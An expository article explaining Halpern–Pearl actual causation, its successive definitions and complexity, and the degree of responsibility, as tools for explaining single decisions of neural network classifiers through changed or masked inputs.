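# Halpern–Pearl actual causation and degrees of responsibility as explanations of neural network decisions

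## Explaining one decision of a neural network: changed inputs and causal models

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "refuse". Many classifiers are neural networks, which compute their output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The coefficients in that arithmetic, called weights, are set by a training procedure that adjusts them on a large number of examples. The network usually computes a score between 0 and 1 for each label and returns the label with the highest score. That highest score is its confidence. Nobody wrote a rule for recognising cats, and reading the weights does not reveal one, so no line of code explains why the network labelled a particular photograph "cat".

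One family of explanations comes from the theory of causation. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined actual causation, or what it means for one event to have caused another on a particular occasion. In 2004 Hana Chockler and Halpern added the degree of responsibility, a number for how much each cause counts. Chockler had come to the subject from program checking. When she, Halpern and her doctoral supervisor first brought causation into that field in 2002, hardly anyone paid attention, according to *Explaining AI with the help of philosophy* (Chen, 2024), which draws on an interview with her. By the time Halpern died in February 2026 (*A Renaissance Man*, The Cornell Daily Sun, 2026), researchers were using his definitions to explain single outputs of neural networks.

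*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) calls an explanation local if it applies to only one image and global if it covers a whole class of images. A global explanation of "cat" might be that the network relies heavily on the texture of fur. That could be true and still not help explain the network's decision about a photograph in which the fur lies in shadow. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) similarly distinguishes everyday explanations of why a particular fact occurred from scientific explanations of general relationships. Explanations based on actual causation are of the everyday kind.

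Chockler and colleagues also assume black-box access, meaning that the person who wants the explanation can only submit inputs and read outputs, without seeing the weights or the layers in between. A commercial system may return only the top label. With black-box access, the only kind of experiment available is to change the input and look at the output again.

### Changing the input

A perturbation counterfactual is a changed input, with everything else left as it was, that makes the network give a different output. The well-known early statement is Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which focuses on people subject to automated decisions under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. In their standard example, an applicant learns that the bank refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered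 her one at £45,000. In general form, the classifier returned score $p$ because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned $p'$ if those variables had had other values and all the others had stayed the same.

Many changes will usually do the job, and Wachter and colleagues prefer the smallest, which they call the "closest possible world". For an input $x$, a network $f$ and a desired output $y'$, they look for the new input $x'$ that solves

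$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

The first term penalises an output that misses the target, and the second penalises distance from the original input. In practice they raise $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to $y'$. For $d$ they suggest adding up the changes in all the features, each divided by how widely that feature normally varies, because this measure tends to give answers that change only a few features.

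Wachter and colleagues tried counterfactual explanations on a small network, with 941 weights, that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and the score on the entrance exam, the LSAT. For each of five students, they asked what would have to differ for the prediction to be exactly average. For one student with an LSAT score of 39 and a prediction a little above average, the answer was an LSAT score of 34. For a black student with a score of 28 and a prediction well below average, the answer was a score of 33.5 and "white" in place of "black". This explanation showed that the prediction depended on race, without anyone having to analyze the weights. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, since each counterfactual describes only some of the things the decision depends on.

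Explaining a decision through changed inputs has some legal support. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held, in case C-203/22, that it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, and that giving them only the algorithm is not a sufficient explanation.

The smallest change that flips the label of a photograph is often an adversarial perturbation, which people can barely see and which explains very little. Wachter and colleagues thought that such images fall slightly outside the space of real ones, and that counterfactuals for images needed more research before anyone could rely on them. Researchers who explain image classifiers therefore tend to use masking: they replace a set of pixels with a neutral value, not necessarily black, and check whether the label stays the same. Masking has a similar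 weakness, because a cat with a grey rectangle over its head is also unlike most photographs. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) acknowledges that virtually every masked image its method produces lies outside the range of images on which the network was trained.

### Ears or a tail

Consider a toy classifier that returns "cat" if the ears are visible, or the tail, or both, and otherwise returns "no cat".

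| Ears | Tail | Label |
|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | cat |
| masked | visible | cat |
| visible | masked | cat |
| masked | masked | no cat |

When a photograph shows both the ears and the tail, masking either one alone leaves the label "cat" because the other is still visible. Someone who changes one part at a time would wrongly conclude that neither affected the label, even though this classifier responds only to ears and tails.

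The but-for test, familiar from law, fails here. It counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it, so it breaks down under overdetermination, where several causes are present and each would have been enough. Chen gives the example of someone who walks home in the rain and is also soaked by a passing car. Removing either the rain or the car would still have left her wet. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) extends this criticism to counterfactual explanations in machine learning generally, arguing that they implement but-for reasoning and so miss overdetermination. They also miss preemption, where one cause produces the outcome but a backup would have produced it in that cause's absence.

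The pattern in this toy example is common in real images. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, observe that an image usually has more than one explanation. In a photograph of a cat, the ears and nose might be enough for a network to label it a cat, and so might the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. A real network's confidence would probably fall somewhat if the ears were removed, and one could take the drop as a sign of their influence, but the drop may be slight if the image has enough redundancy.

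Masking both the ears and the tail does flip the label. The method of Wachter and colleagues allows several variables to change at once, so a search for the smallest sufficient change would return the pair. Under Woydt and colleagues' own definition, a but-for cause can also be a set of facts, provided no smaller set inside it would do, so the ears and tail together qualify. The complaint is therefore fair against testing one part at a time but much weaker against testing sets.

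A search for the smallest change that alters a decision leaves out every cause outside that change. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, gives the example of a black-box classifier with four yes-or-no features that assigns the label 0 to the input (1, 0, 0, 1). Changing the first feature alone turns the label to 1. Changing the second alone, or the third and fourth together, leaves the label at 0, but changing the second, third and fourth together turns it to 1. The smallest counterfactual includes only the first feature. Bertossi also counts the second feature's value as a cause, but a weaker one, because changing it affects the label only in combination with other changes.

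### Variables, equations and interventions

Halpern and Pearl's definitions use a structural causal model, which is a set of variables and equations for how their values depend on one another. Exogenous, or background, variables get their values from outside the model. Every other variable is endogenous and has exactly one equation, which gives its value in terms of the other variables.

For the toy, let $E$ be 1 if the ears are visible and 0 if not, let $T$ do the same for the tail, and let $C$ be 1 if the label is "cat". Two background variables, $U_E$ and $U_T$, stand for whatever settled which parts of the animal the picture shows. The equations are

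$$E = U_E, \qquad T = U_T, \qquad C = \max(E, T).$$

A context is a setting of the background variables. If no variable depends on itself through a chain of equations, the context fixes the value of every other variable. In the context $U_E = 1$, $U_T = 1$, both parts are visible and $C = 1$. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) describes the result as the actual world, in which questions about causes are answered.

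An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its equation. To intervene on the ears, we replace $E = U_E$ with $E = 0$, leave the other equations and the context unchanged, and solve again. $T$ is still 1, so $C$ is still 1. Chockler and Halpern write this result as $[E \leftarrow 0](C = 1)$, meaning "after setting $E$ to 0, $C$ is 1". Setting both $E$ and $T$ to 0 gives $C = 0$.

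Unlike equations in ordinary algebra, these equations run in one direction only. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with $X = U + Y$. If $U = 2$ and $Y = 3$, then $X$ is 5, but this does not mean that the model also contains the equation $Y = X - U$. In the toy example, forcing the label to "no cat" would not change the ears or the tail.

These interventions match the table of masked images line by line because the toy example is a depth-2 model, in which the inputs do not affect one another and all feed directly into one output. Chockler and Halpern model an image classifier in the same way, with one variable for each pixel and one for the output, and every possible combination of pixel values corresponds to some context. Intervening on a pixel therefore gives the same output as submitting a picture in which that pixel was different to begin with. So far, the causal model has added little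 beyond a notation for masking.

### The classifier and the world

A causal model of a classifier differs from a causal model of what its inputs describe. An animal has cat's ears and a cat's tail because it is a cat. A causal model of the animal would have a variable for what kind of animal it is, with arrows to the ears and the tail. Changing that variable from cat to rabbit would change both at once, so being a cat would be a but-for cause of the label. The depth-2 model starts from the picture and has no such variable.

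Chockler and colleagues argue that the depth-2 model describes image classification accurately and is not just a convenient approximation. Image classifiers, they say, act on data and not on what the data represent, and covering some pixels of a photograph does not change the others. They allow that the assumption may fail for some networks, such as concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people have named and then compute the label from those. In an earlier paper, Chockler and Halpern are less sure. They give an example in which switching on one pixel turns off another, suggest that the pixels of an image may well be causally connected, and call for methods that take such connections into account. The later view looks right for masking an existing photograph, since masking edits a file and leaves the unmasked pixels as they were.

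Changing inputs is harder in records about people, where one entry can cause another. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026), a paper on software that predicts how a running process will end, discusses a record with an organ failure followed by the cardiac arrest that it caused. Deleting the arrest and keeping the organ failure may flip the prediction, but it breaks the causal link between the two. Wachter and colleagues say openly that they use no causal model and treat the variables as independent. This is partly because one purpose of their explanations is to let people find errors in their data, and an error in one entry need not spread to the next. They also thought that an accurate causal model of, say, age, pregnancies and body mass would be extremely difficult to build and to explain to lay people, and might be irrelevant. In their view, such an explanation describes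 the decision-maker's beliefs, which need not reflect reality. For example, if someone trusts a man because he is a Capricorn, his star sign correctly explains the trust.

That seems a sound reason to leave the world out of the causal model when explaining why the network produced an output, but it is a poor reason to do so when advising a patient or an applicant on what to do next.

Another case shows that testing changed inputs can miss something even when the question is only about the decision. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine an Old Boys' Club Bank that checks the credit scores of male applicants and rejects everyone else without checking. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is refused. If she were a man, the bank would have checked her score and still refused her, and if her credit were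 good, it would have refused her without checking. The but-for test, applied to each feature in turn, therefore finds no cause. Testing pairs does not help much either. As a table of inputs and outputs, the policy is to lend only to men with good credit, so gender and credit enter it in the same way, and no series of changed applications could distinguish their roles.

Yet the bank never looked at Alice's credit. To represent this, the model needs a variable between the inputs and the output for whether the applicant failed a credit check. Urbaniak and colleagues, following Halpern, hold that variable at its actual value (Alice failed no check) while they change her gender, and the loan is approved. Her gender therefore counts as a cause, and her credit does not. The definition of actual cause specifies which variables may be held fixed and at what values. But black-box access to the bank's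 decisions would not reveal the intermediate variable.

This leaves two questions about using Halpern and Pearl's definitions on neural networks. The first is what they add to changing an input and watching the output, especially in a depth-2 model, which has nothing between the inputs and the label to hold fixed. The second is how they can explain why a network chose one label instead of another. Miller surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and concluded that people ask why an event happened instead of some other event, which he calls the foil, rather than simply why it happened. His example is "Why is this a spider instead of a beetle?" The choice of foil doesn't matter for the ears-or-tail classifier because it has only one alternative label. If it could also answer "fox" or "dog", masking the ears and tail might turn "cat" into "fox", which wouldn't help someone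 who had expected "dog". Wachter and colleagues' method already allows for a foil because the searcher picks the target $y'$ in advance, so a causal account of "why this rather than that?" would have to improve on that search.

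## Two rocks and a bottle: what counts as an actual cause

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's throw was just as accurate, so his rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later if hers had not. Most people say that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter and that Billy's did not. Under the but-for test, neither throw is a cause, because the bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown. This is a case of preemption, which any definition of actual causation has to handle.

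A simple model has three variables, each 1 for yes or 0 for no: $ST$ for "Suzy throws", $BT$ for "Billy throws" and $BS$ for "the bottle shatters", with $BS = \max(ST, BT)$. This is the ears-or-tail classifier with other names. Suzy and Billy play the same part in it, so no definition that uses only these equations could single out Suzy. The difference between them is that her rock hit the bottle and his did not. Halpern and Pearl therefore add $SH$ for "Suzy's rock hits the bottle" and $BH$ for "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle". Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, use equations that amount to

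$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT \land \neg SH, \qquad BS = SH \lor BH.$$

The middle equation encodes the order of events, since Billy's rock hits the bottle only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit it.

### The 2015 definition

Halpern and Pearl's definition exists in three versions, from 2001, 2005 and 2015. The last is the simplest, and it comes from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Take a model $M$ and a context $u$. Let $X$ be one or more variables with actual values $x$, and let $\varphi$ be the outcome. Then $X = x$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ if three conditions hold:

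- AC1: $X = x$ and $\varphi$ are both true in the context.
- AC2: there is a set $W$ of other variables, with actual values $w^*$, and a different setting $x'$ of $X$, such that $(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x', W \leftarrow w^*]\,\neg\varphi$. In words, if we change $X$ while holding $W$ at the values it actually had, the outcome goes away.
- AC3: $X$ is minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it satisfies AC2.

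AC1 excludes things that did not happen. AC3 excludes causes with unnecessary parts. Without it, Halpern notes, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. AC2 is the but-for test, except that some of the other variables may be held fixed at their actual values. The set of fixed variables, $W$, is the contingency. $W$ may be empty, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause.

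The table gives the values of all five variables when both children throw, and after three interventions.

| | $ST$ | $BT$ | $SH$ | $BH$ | $BS$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, $BH$ held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If we only stop Suzy from throwing, Billy's rock hits and the bottle shatters anyway. But Billy's rock did not actually hit an intact bottle, so under AC2 we can hold $BH$ at 0. With $BH$ held at 0, the bottle survives when Suzy does not throw, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw fails this test. If he does not throw, the bottle survives only if $SH$ is 0, but $SH$ was actually 1. Holding any of the other variables at their actual values changes nothing, because they keep those values anyway when he does not throw.

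In the third row, Billy throws accurately and no other rock is in the way, yet his rock does not hit. The model allows this because an intervention overrides an equation. Halpern and Pass admit that freezing variables at their actual values looks ad hoc at first, and defend it with an example about loans. Suppose an applicant's gender affects her salary and how reliable the bank thinks she is, and both of these affect the decision. Someone who accepts salary as a legitimate consideration, but not prejudice about reliability, may want to know how gender affects the decision through salary alone. To find out, they can change gender and hold perceived reliability at its actual value. Which variables are frozen determines the route through which the cause can act. In the same way, Suzy's throw is a but-for cause if we hold fixed that Billy's rock does not hit.

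Halpern and Pass go on to extend this idea, that a cause is a but-for cause given some further true fact, to frameworks that have no structural equations. Their paper appeared three months before Halpern's death in February 2026. (Halpern and Pearl also have a separate definition of explanation, which takes into account what the person asking already knows.)

### Why the definition changed twice

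Halpern and Pearl published the original version in *Causes and Explanations* in 2001. It was more liberal about contingencies, letting one set the other variables to any values, including values they never had. One could show that Suzy's throw was a cause by supposing that Billy had not thrown, but one could equally suppose that Suzy had not thrown, and then the bottle would depend on Billy's throw. To avoid counting Billy's throw as a cause, the definition adds a sufficiency condition. With the suspected cause in place and the contingency in force, the outcome must still happen even if we reset any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition. If Billy throws, Suzy does not, and we reset $BH$ to its actual value of 0, no rock hits the bottle, so it does not break.

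In 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case that the original definition got wrong. Either of two gunmen can kill a prisoner: B, whose gun works only if A has loaded it, or C, who loads his own. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. Under the original definition, A's loading is a cause of the death, because if B had shot and C had not, the prisoner's life would have depended on it. The 2005 version therefore requires the outcome to hold, with the candidate cause in place, under every part of the contingency as well as the whole. If C had not shot and B had still not shot, the prisoner would have lived even though A loaded the gun, so the loading is no longer a cause.

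The philosopher Brad Weslake gave a further counterexample, a lamp with three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1. The lamp is on if at least two switches are in the same position. Switch A is at 1, and B and C are both at −1. Intuitively, A has nothing to do with the lamp being on, but under the 2005 definition it is a cause, because if B had been at 1, the lamp would have depended on A. Jonathan Livengood gave a similar counterexample, an election that a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. The two people who voted against her are not causes of her victory, but adding a third candidate who gets no votes makes them causes under the 2005 definition.

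All these verdicts rely on supposing something that did not happen, such as switch B being at 1. The 2015 definition forbids that. Halpern argues for the change on the grounds that when people defend the verdict on Suzy, they point to what actually happened, namely that her rock hit and Billy's did not. The change also makes the sufficiency condition unnecessary, since holding variables at their actual values cannot change the outcome while the suspected cause stays in place. The new definition is also strictly more demanding. Halpern proved that any single fact that is part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under both earlier ones.

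### When either cause would have been enough

The stricter rule has a drawback in cases of overdetermination. Suppose lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned it down. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, each is a cause, because we can test one while supposing the other absent. Under the 2015 definition, neither is a cause alone. When we test the lightning, we may hold the match only at its actual value, dropped, so the forest burns with or without lightning. We have to change both to save the forest, so the cause is the pair, and the lightning and the match are each *part* of a cause.

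That sounds unnatural, and Halpern concedes that calling the lightning a cause outright might count in favour of the older versions. He answers that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes. The 2015 definition also distinguishes this fire from one that needed both the lightning and the match, in which each would be a separate cause. In another of his examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a cause. If it takes 50, only the two together are. If it takes 80, A alone is the cause under the 2015 definition. Under the older ones, whether B is also a cause at 80 kilograms depends on whether A could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79, which is a strange basis for judging B. Halpern is not sure what the right answer is, though B would typically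 count as a contributing cause in law.

The 2015 definition likewise treats the ears and tail as one joint cause of the ears-or-tail classifier's output. More generally, the inputs in a depth-2 model do not affect one another, so holding an input at its actual value is the same as leaving it alone. AC2 then reduces to the but-for test applied to sets, and the actual causes among the inputs are exactly the minimal sets of inputs that can be changed to alter the output.

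### How hard it is to check

Halpern proved that deciding whether a single variable's value is an actual cause is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, even if finding the proof may take very long. Here the proof lists the variables to hold fixed and the new value of the suspected cause, and the computer checks it by solving the equations with those settings to see whether the outcome goes away. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and nobody has found one.

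The proof starts from the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$ makes a logical formula true. Given a formula, we build a model in which $X_0$ copies the background variable, each of $X_1, \dots, X_n$ copies $X_0$, and $Y$ is 1 if $X_0$ is 1 and the formula is true. In the context where everything is 0, we ask whether $X_0 = 0$ is a cause of $Y = 0$. Changing $X_0$ to 1 sets every other $X_i$ to 1, except those we hold at 0, so each choice of which variables to hold gives one assignment. Therefore $X_0 = 0$ is a cause exactly when some assignment makes the formula true.

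When the suspected cause consists of several variables, we must also check that no smaller set would do. This check is in co-NP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a quickly checkable proof. Here, the proof is a smaller set that works. Problems that combine one NP condition with one co-NP condition form the class DP, and Halpern proved that deciding actual causes in general is DP-complete.

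The older definitions are harder to check because their sufficiency condition requires whoever proposes a contingency to show that the outcome survives every way of resetting the other variables. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues proved in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) that the 2005 version is complete for a class one level above DP. The 2001 version is NP-complete if every variable has only two values, and harder otherwise. Some kinds of model are easier, such as fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace a system's failure back to failures of its components. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) shows that the 2015 version takes only polynomial time on them, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size, while both older versions are NP-complete.

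Depth-2 models also avoid part of the difficulty. If each region of an image is either visible or masked, testing one region takes one more run of the network. Testing a set of $k$ regions takes one run to check whether masking them all changes the label, then up to $2^k - 2$ more to rule out every smaller set. For 20 regions, that is about a million runs.

### The antidote and the pens

A more basic objection is that two situations can have the same equations and still call for different verdicts. In an example that Christopher Hitchcock adapted from Eric Hiddleston, an assassin who has poison changes his mind and leaves it out of the victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. The victim survives exactly when there is no poison or there is an antidote. This equation has the same form as the one for the forest fire, with "no poison" in place of the lightning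 and "antidote" in place of the match. Yet most people say that the match helped cause the fire and that the antidote did not save anyone. Hall (2007), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, argued that the deepest problem with such accounts is that they don't distinguish a system's default state from deviations from it. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, agreed that causality involves more than the equations.

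The 2015 definition only partly solves this problem. The antidote is no longer a cause by itself, but it is still part of one, together with the assassin's restraint, just as the match is part of the cause of the fire. Another story is a counterexample to all three versions. Two bodyguards want to look like heroes. The first puts in an antidote, and the second adds poison only once the antidote is in. The victim survives, and if we hold the poison fixed, his survival depends on the antidote. All three versions therefore count the antidote as a cause of his survival, although without it there would have been no poison.

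Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, add an ordering of possible worlds by how normal they are. A world assigns a value to each variable in the model. The world that demonstrates the dependence must be at least as normal as the actual one. In the forest fire example, that world has no lightning and no arson, so it is more normal than what happened. In the first antidote story, it has poison and no antidote. Poisoning coffee is less normal than leaving it alone, but so is adding an antidote, and Halpern and Hitchcock treat the two worlds as incomparable. The antidote therefore does not count as a cause. In the story of the two bodyguards, the second bodyguard adds poison in the demonstrating world without waiting for the antidote. This contradicts the story, and Halpern rejects that world as abnormal.

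Experiments suggest that people do reason like this. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser told participants about a receptionist who ran out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant had each taken one. Only assistants were allowed to take pens. Participants rated the claim that each person caused the problem on a scale from −3 to 3, and the average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. The two have the same role in the equations. When other researchers repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7, the averages were 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. The professor was again rated higher, but his rating was near the midpoint of the scale, so the participants were hardly sure that he was a cause.

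One objection is that causation now depends on opinions about what is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations are objective once someone has chosen suitable variables. They see no reason to expect the same objectivity from actual causation, which they consider a more specialised notion that people use to assign responsibility after the fact. This fairly describes how people talk, but it makes actual causation less attractive for reporting what a machine did.

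The normality requirement also fits awkwardly with the 2015 definition. Under that definition, the only world that shows Suzy's throw to be a cause is one in which Billy throws accurately, meets no obstacle, and yet does not hit the bottle. That world is hardly more normal than what happened. The older definitions could use an ordinary world in which neither child throws. The requirement would be even worse for image classifiers because, taken literally, it would disqualify nearly every masked photograph.

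### Choosing the variables

Suzy's throw became a cause only when the model included $SH$ and $BH$. Critics object that this lets a modeler get any verdict by adding variables. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, answers that in the disputed examples the simple model usually fits two different stories, and the extra variables distinguish them. Weslake's lamp, for example, lights when at least two of its three switches share a position. Since there are three positions, this happens exactly when some position is empty, so the same model also fits a lamp that lights when some position is empty. In that story switch A does seem to matter, since it is not at 0.

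A voting example from the philosopher Clark Glymour and his co-authors shows that the 2015 definition needs such variables too. Five people vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first differs, the first one's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so they go. The first voter is a but-for cause. The second is not, because if she had voted to stay, the last four would have agreed and the first voter's choice would have won. Halpern's intuition is that both are causes, and he gets that result by adding a variable for each of the three rules. We may then hold the second rule inactive, as it actually was, so that if the second voter changes her vote, the majority decides and they stay.

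Halpern proved that, under the 2005 definition, the verdict on whether something is a cause can flip back and forth infinitely often as one adds variables to the model, even if every addition preserves all the relations among the old variables. If normality is taken into account, an addition can turn a cause into a non-cause but never the reverse. Halpern and Hitchcock's *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) concludes that anyone who relies on a causal model must justify the choice of model, and that this needs far more work before people use such models in applications. The problem is milder for neural networks in one respect, because the program determines the variables inside it and how they depend on one another. Researchers still choose whether to treat pixels, regions or internal units as the possible causes.

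### Testing by examples, and rival definitions

All of this argument relies on inventing small stories and consulting intuition, a method that Glymour, Danks and colleagues (2010) object to in *Actual causation*. They argue that the stories make up an infinitesimal fraction of the possible cases, and that there is no reason to think philosophers' judgements about them set a standard for anyone else. The number of possible cases is indeed huge, since five yes-or-no votes alone allow more than four billion voting rules. Glymour and colleagues deny that the standard methods will lead to a correct account, but not that one could exist. Halpern replied in 2015 that he knew of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and thought the best one could do was to show that a definition is useful. In their review of Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality*, Rosenberg and Glymour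 say that such theories aim to provide a guide to which events caused which when almost everything else is known. That condition rarely holds in a court case, but it comes much closer to holding for a neural network, because anyone with access can run the network again on as many inputs as they like.

Other definitions also have counterexamples. Hitchcock (2001) proposed that one thing causes another if, along a single path through the model, the first is a but-for cause of the second when every variable off the path is held at its actual value. In Halpern's counterexample, $A$ switches on both $B$ and $C$, either of which switches on $D$. $D$ would not be on without $A$, so $A$ is a cause. But testing the path through $B$ requires holding $C$ at 1, which keeps $D$ on whatever $A$ does. The path through $C$ fails in the same way. Hall (2007) considered an account in which a contingency may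 not change the value of any variable on the path. Suppose that two people vote for a measure that needs one vote, and that a machine counts the votes. Testing the first voter means supposing that the second voted against. This changes the machine's count from 2 to 1, which the account forbids, so neither voter counts as a cause. Hall also criticised structural-equation accounts in that paper and offered a new theory, but Hitchcock (2009) gave counterexamples to it.

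Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, also thinks that testing definitions on examples cannot produce a consensus, and returns to an older idea that Pearl started from: a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. Beckers formalises sufficiency in six ways and necessity in two, compares the resulting twelve definitions with Halpern and Pearl's, and recommends one of them. Informally, the idea suits overdetermination well. In the photograph with both ears and tail visible, the ears alone are sufficient for "cat", and a set containing only the ears is no longer sufficient once they are removed. The ears are therefore a cause on their own, as is the tail, whereas under the 2015 definition only the pair is a cause.

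## Eleven votes and a Boolean formula: the degree of responsibility

Halpern and Pearl define causation as all or nothing. Under their original definition, if a candidate wins an election 11–0, each of the eleven voters is a cause of the victory. If the vote is 6–5, each of the winner's six voters is also a cause, even though a single vote seems to matter much more in that election.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, express the difference as a number. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

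$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on the cause. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. At 11–0, five other voters have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before any remaining supporter's vote is decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. At 6–5, nothing else has to change. Each of the six has degree 1, and the five who voted for the loser have degree 0. At 1001–0 the degree is 1/501.

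The number therefore measures how redundant a cause is. Chockler and Halpern first used it to check programs. If a program has to reach a state with some property at least once, and three of its states have the property, each of them has degree 1/3. The program would still meet the requirement if any two of them lacked the property.

### The later formula

Under the 2015 definition of causation, no single voter is a cause of an 11–0 victory. The cause is any six of the votes taken together, so the formula had to change too. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, use the later form to divide up responsibility when a group fails to carry out a plan:

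$$\mathrm{dr}(X=x) = \frac{1}{\min\,(|\vec X| + |\vec W|)}.$$

Here $\vec X$ is an actual cause that includes $X=x$, and $\vec W$ is the set of variables held at their actual values. The minimum runs over all such causes and contingencies. If $X=x$ is not part of any cause, its degree is 0. At 11–0, each cause consists of six votes and no variables need to be held fixed, so each vote again has degree 1/6. At 6–5, each of the six winning votes is a cause by itself and has degree 1.

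The two formulas can disagree when a contingency holds a variable fixed at its actual value. For example, Suzy's throw becomes decisive once we hold fixed that Billy's rock does not hit. His rock did not actually hit, so this changes nothing and the 2004 formula gives her degree 1. The later formula counts the held variable and gives 1/2. Chockler and Halpern add that one may rule out a case in which an accurate throw misses. We then have to suppose that Billy did not throw, and the 2004 formula also gives 1/2.

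In a depth-2 model, no variables need to be held fixed, so an input's degree of responsibility is one divided by the size of the smallest actual cause that contains it. In the ears-or-tail classifier, the ears and the tail each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

Finding the smallest cause is harder than finding a cause. Alechina and colleagues study models whose equations contain no negation, so changes in the right direction never cancel each other out. In such a model, one can quickly find a cause by starting with a large set of changes that alters the outcome and removing them one by one as long as the outcome still changes. The resulting cause is not necessarily the smallest, and they prove that determining the degree of responsibility is NP-complete even in these models.

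Chockler and Halpern also define the degree of blame, which is a person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations he thought possible before he acted. If ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, that marksman has responsibility 1 and the others have 0. If none of them knows who has the live bullet, each has blame 1/10.

### Is one over the count the right number?

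Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests that responsibility might fall exponentially, as $1/2^k$, in some settings. From the start, Chockler and Halpern thought that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They pointed out that a voter has degree 1 in both a 1–0 vote and a 100–99 vote, although a voter in the second case could fairly complain that 99 others voted the same way.

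Another example in the paper is a porch that can bear 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it, another dumps 100, and it collapses. The first person seems more responsible, so the paper proposes weighting the variables. A variable's degree would be its own weight divided by the sum of its weight and the weights of the other variables that have to change. But weights make no difference here, because removing either load would have saved the porch. Nothing else has to change, so both people get 1 with or without weights. (The paper gives 1/2, which looks like a mistake.) Weights matter only when each load would have been enough alone. If the porch could bear only 99 pounds, the two people would get 0.9 and 0.1.

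In a harder case from Halpern, one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3, and both back the winner. If each must cast all their votes as a block, only the first is a cause. If they may split their votes, the second is also a cause, with degree 1/2, because the first voter might have split 4–4. The second voter would have degree 1/2 even if she had one vote and the first voter had 1,000. To fix this, Halpern proposes counting how many changes would make a voter critical. Three of the eight ways the first voter could have moved some of his votes would have made the second voter critical, so her degree would be 3/8. Halpern had not explored the other consequences of this proposal.

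### A team that counts triangles

Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado tested the formula against people's judgements in 2010. Each participant was teamed with three computer players. All four counted the triangles in a complicated diagram, and a rule turned their answers into a win or a loss for the team. The rule added up everyone's errors for one group of participants, used only the worst answer for another, and used only the best for a third. After each round, participants rated how responsible each player was for the result.

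One bad count loses the round under the worst-answer rule, however well the others did, but does no harm under the best-answer rule if anyone else was accurate. Gerstenberg and Lagnado could therefore compare models that treat the same answer differently. One used each player's own accuracy, one applied the but-for test, and the third was Chockler and Halpern's formula. The ratings varied with the rule, and the formula predicted them best.

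That supports the idea that people consider how far a player was from being decisive. It is much weaker evidence for the exact fractions, and Aleksandrowicz and colleagues claim only a qualitative match. Halpern also cites a 2012 study by Ro'i Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, which used teams in which some members had to succeed together and others could stand in for one another. How much people blamed a player depended on the number of ways that player could have been decisive, as well as on how many changes this would have taken. Halpern's 3/8 reflects the number of ways, which the original formula leaves out.

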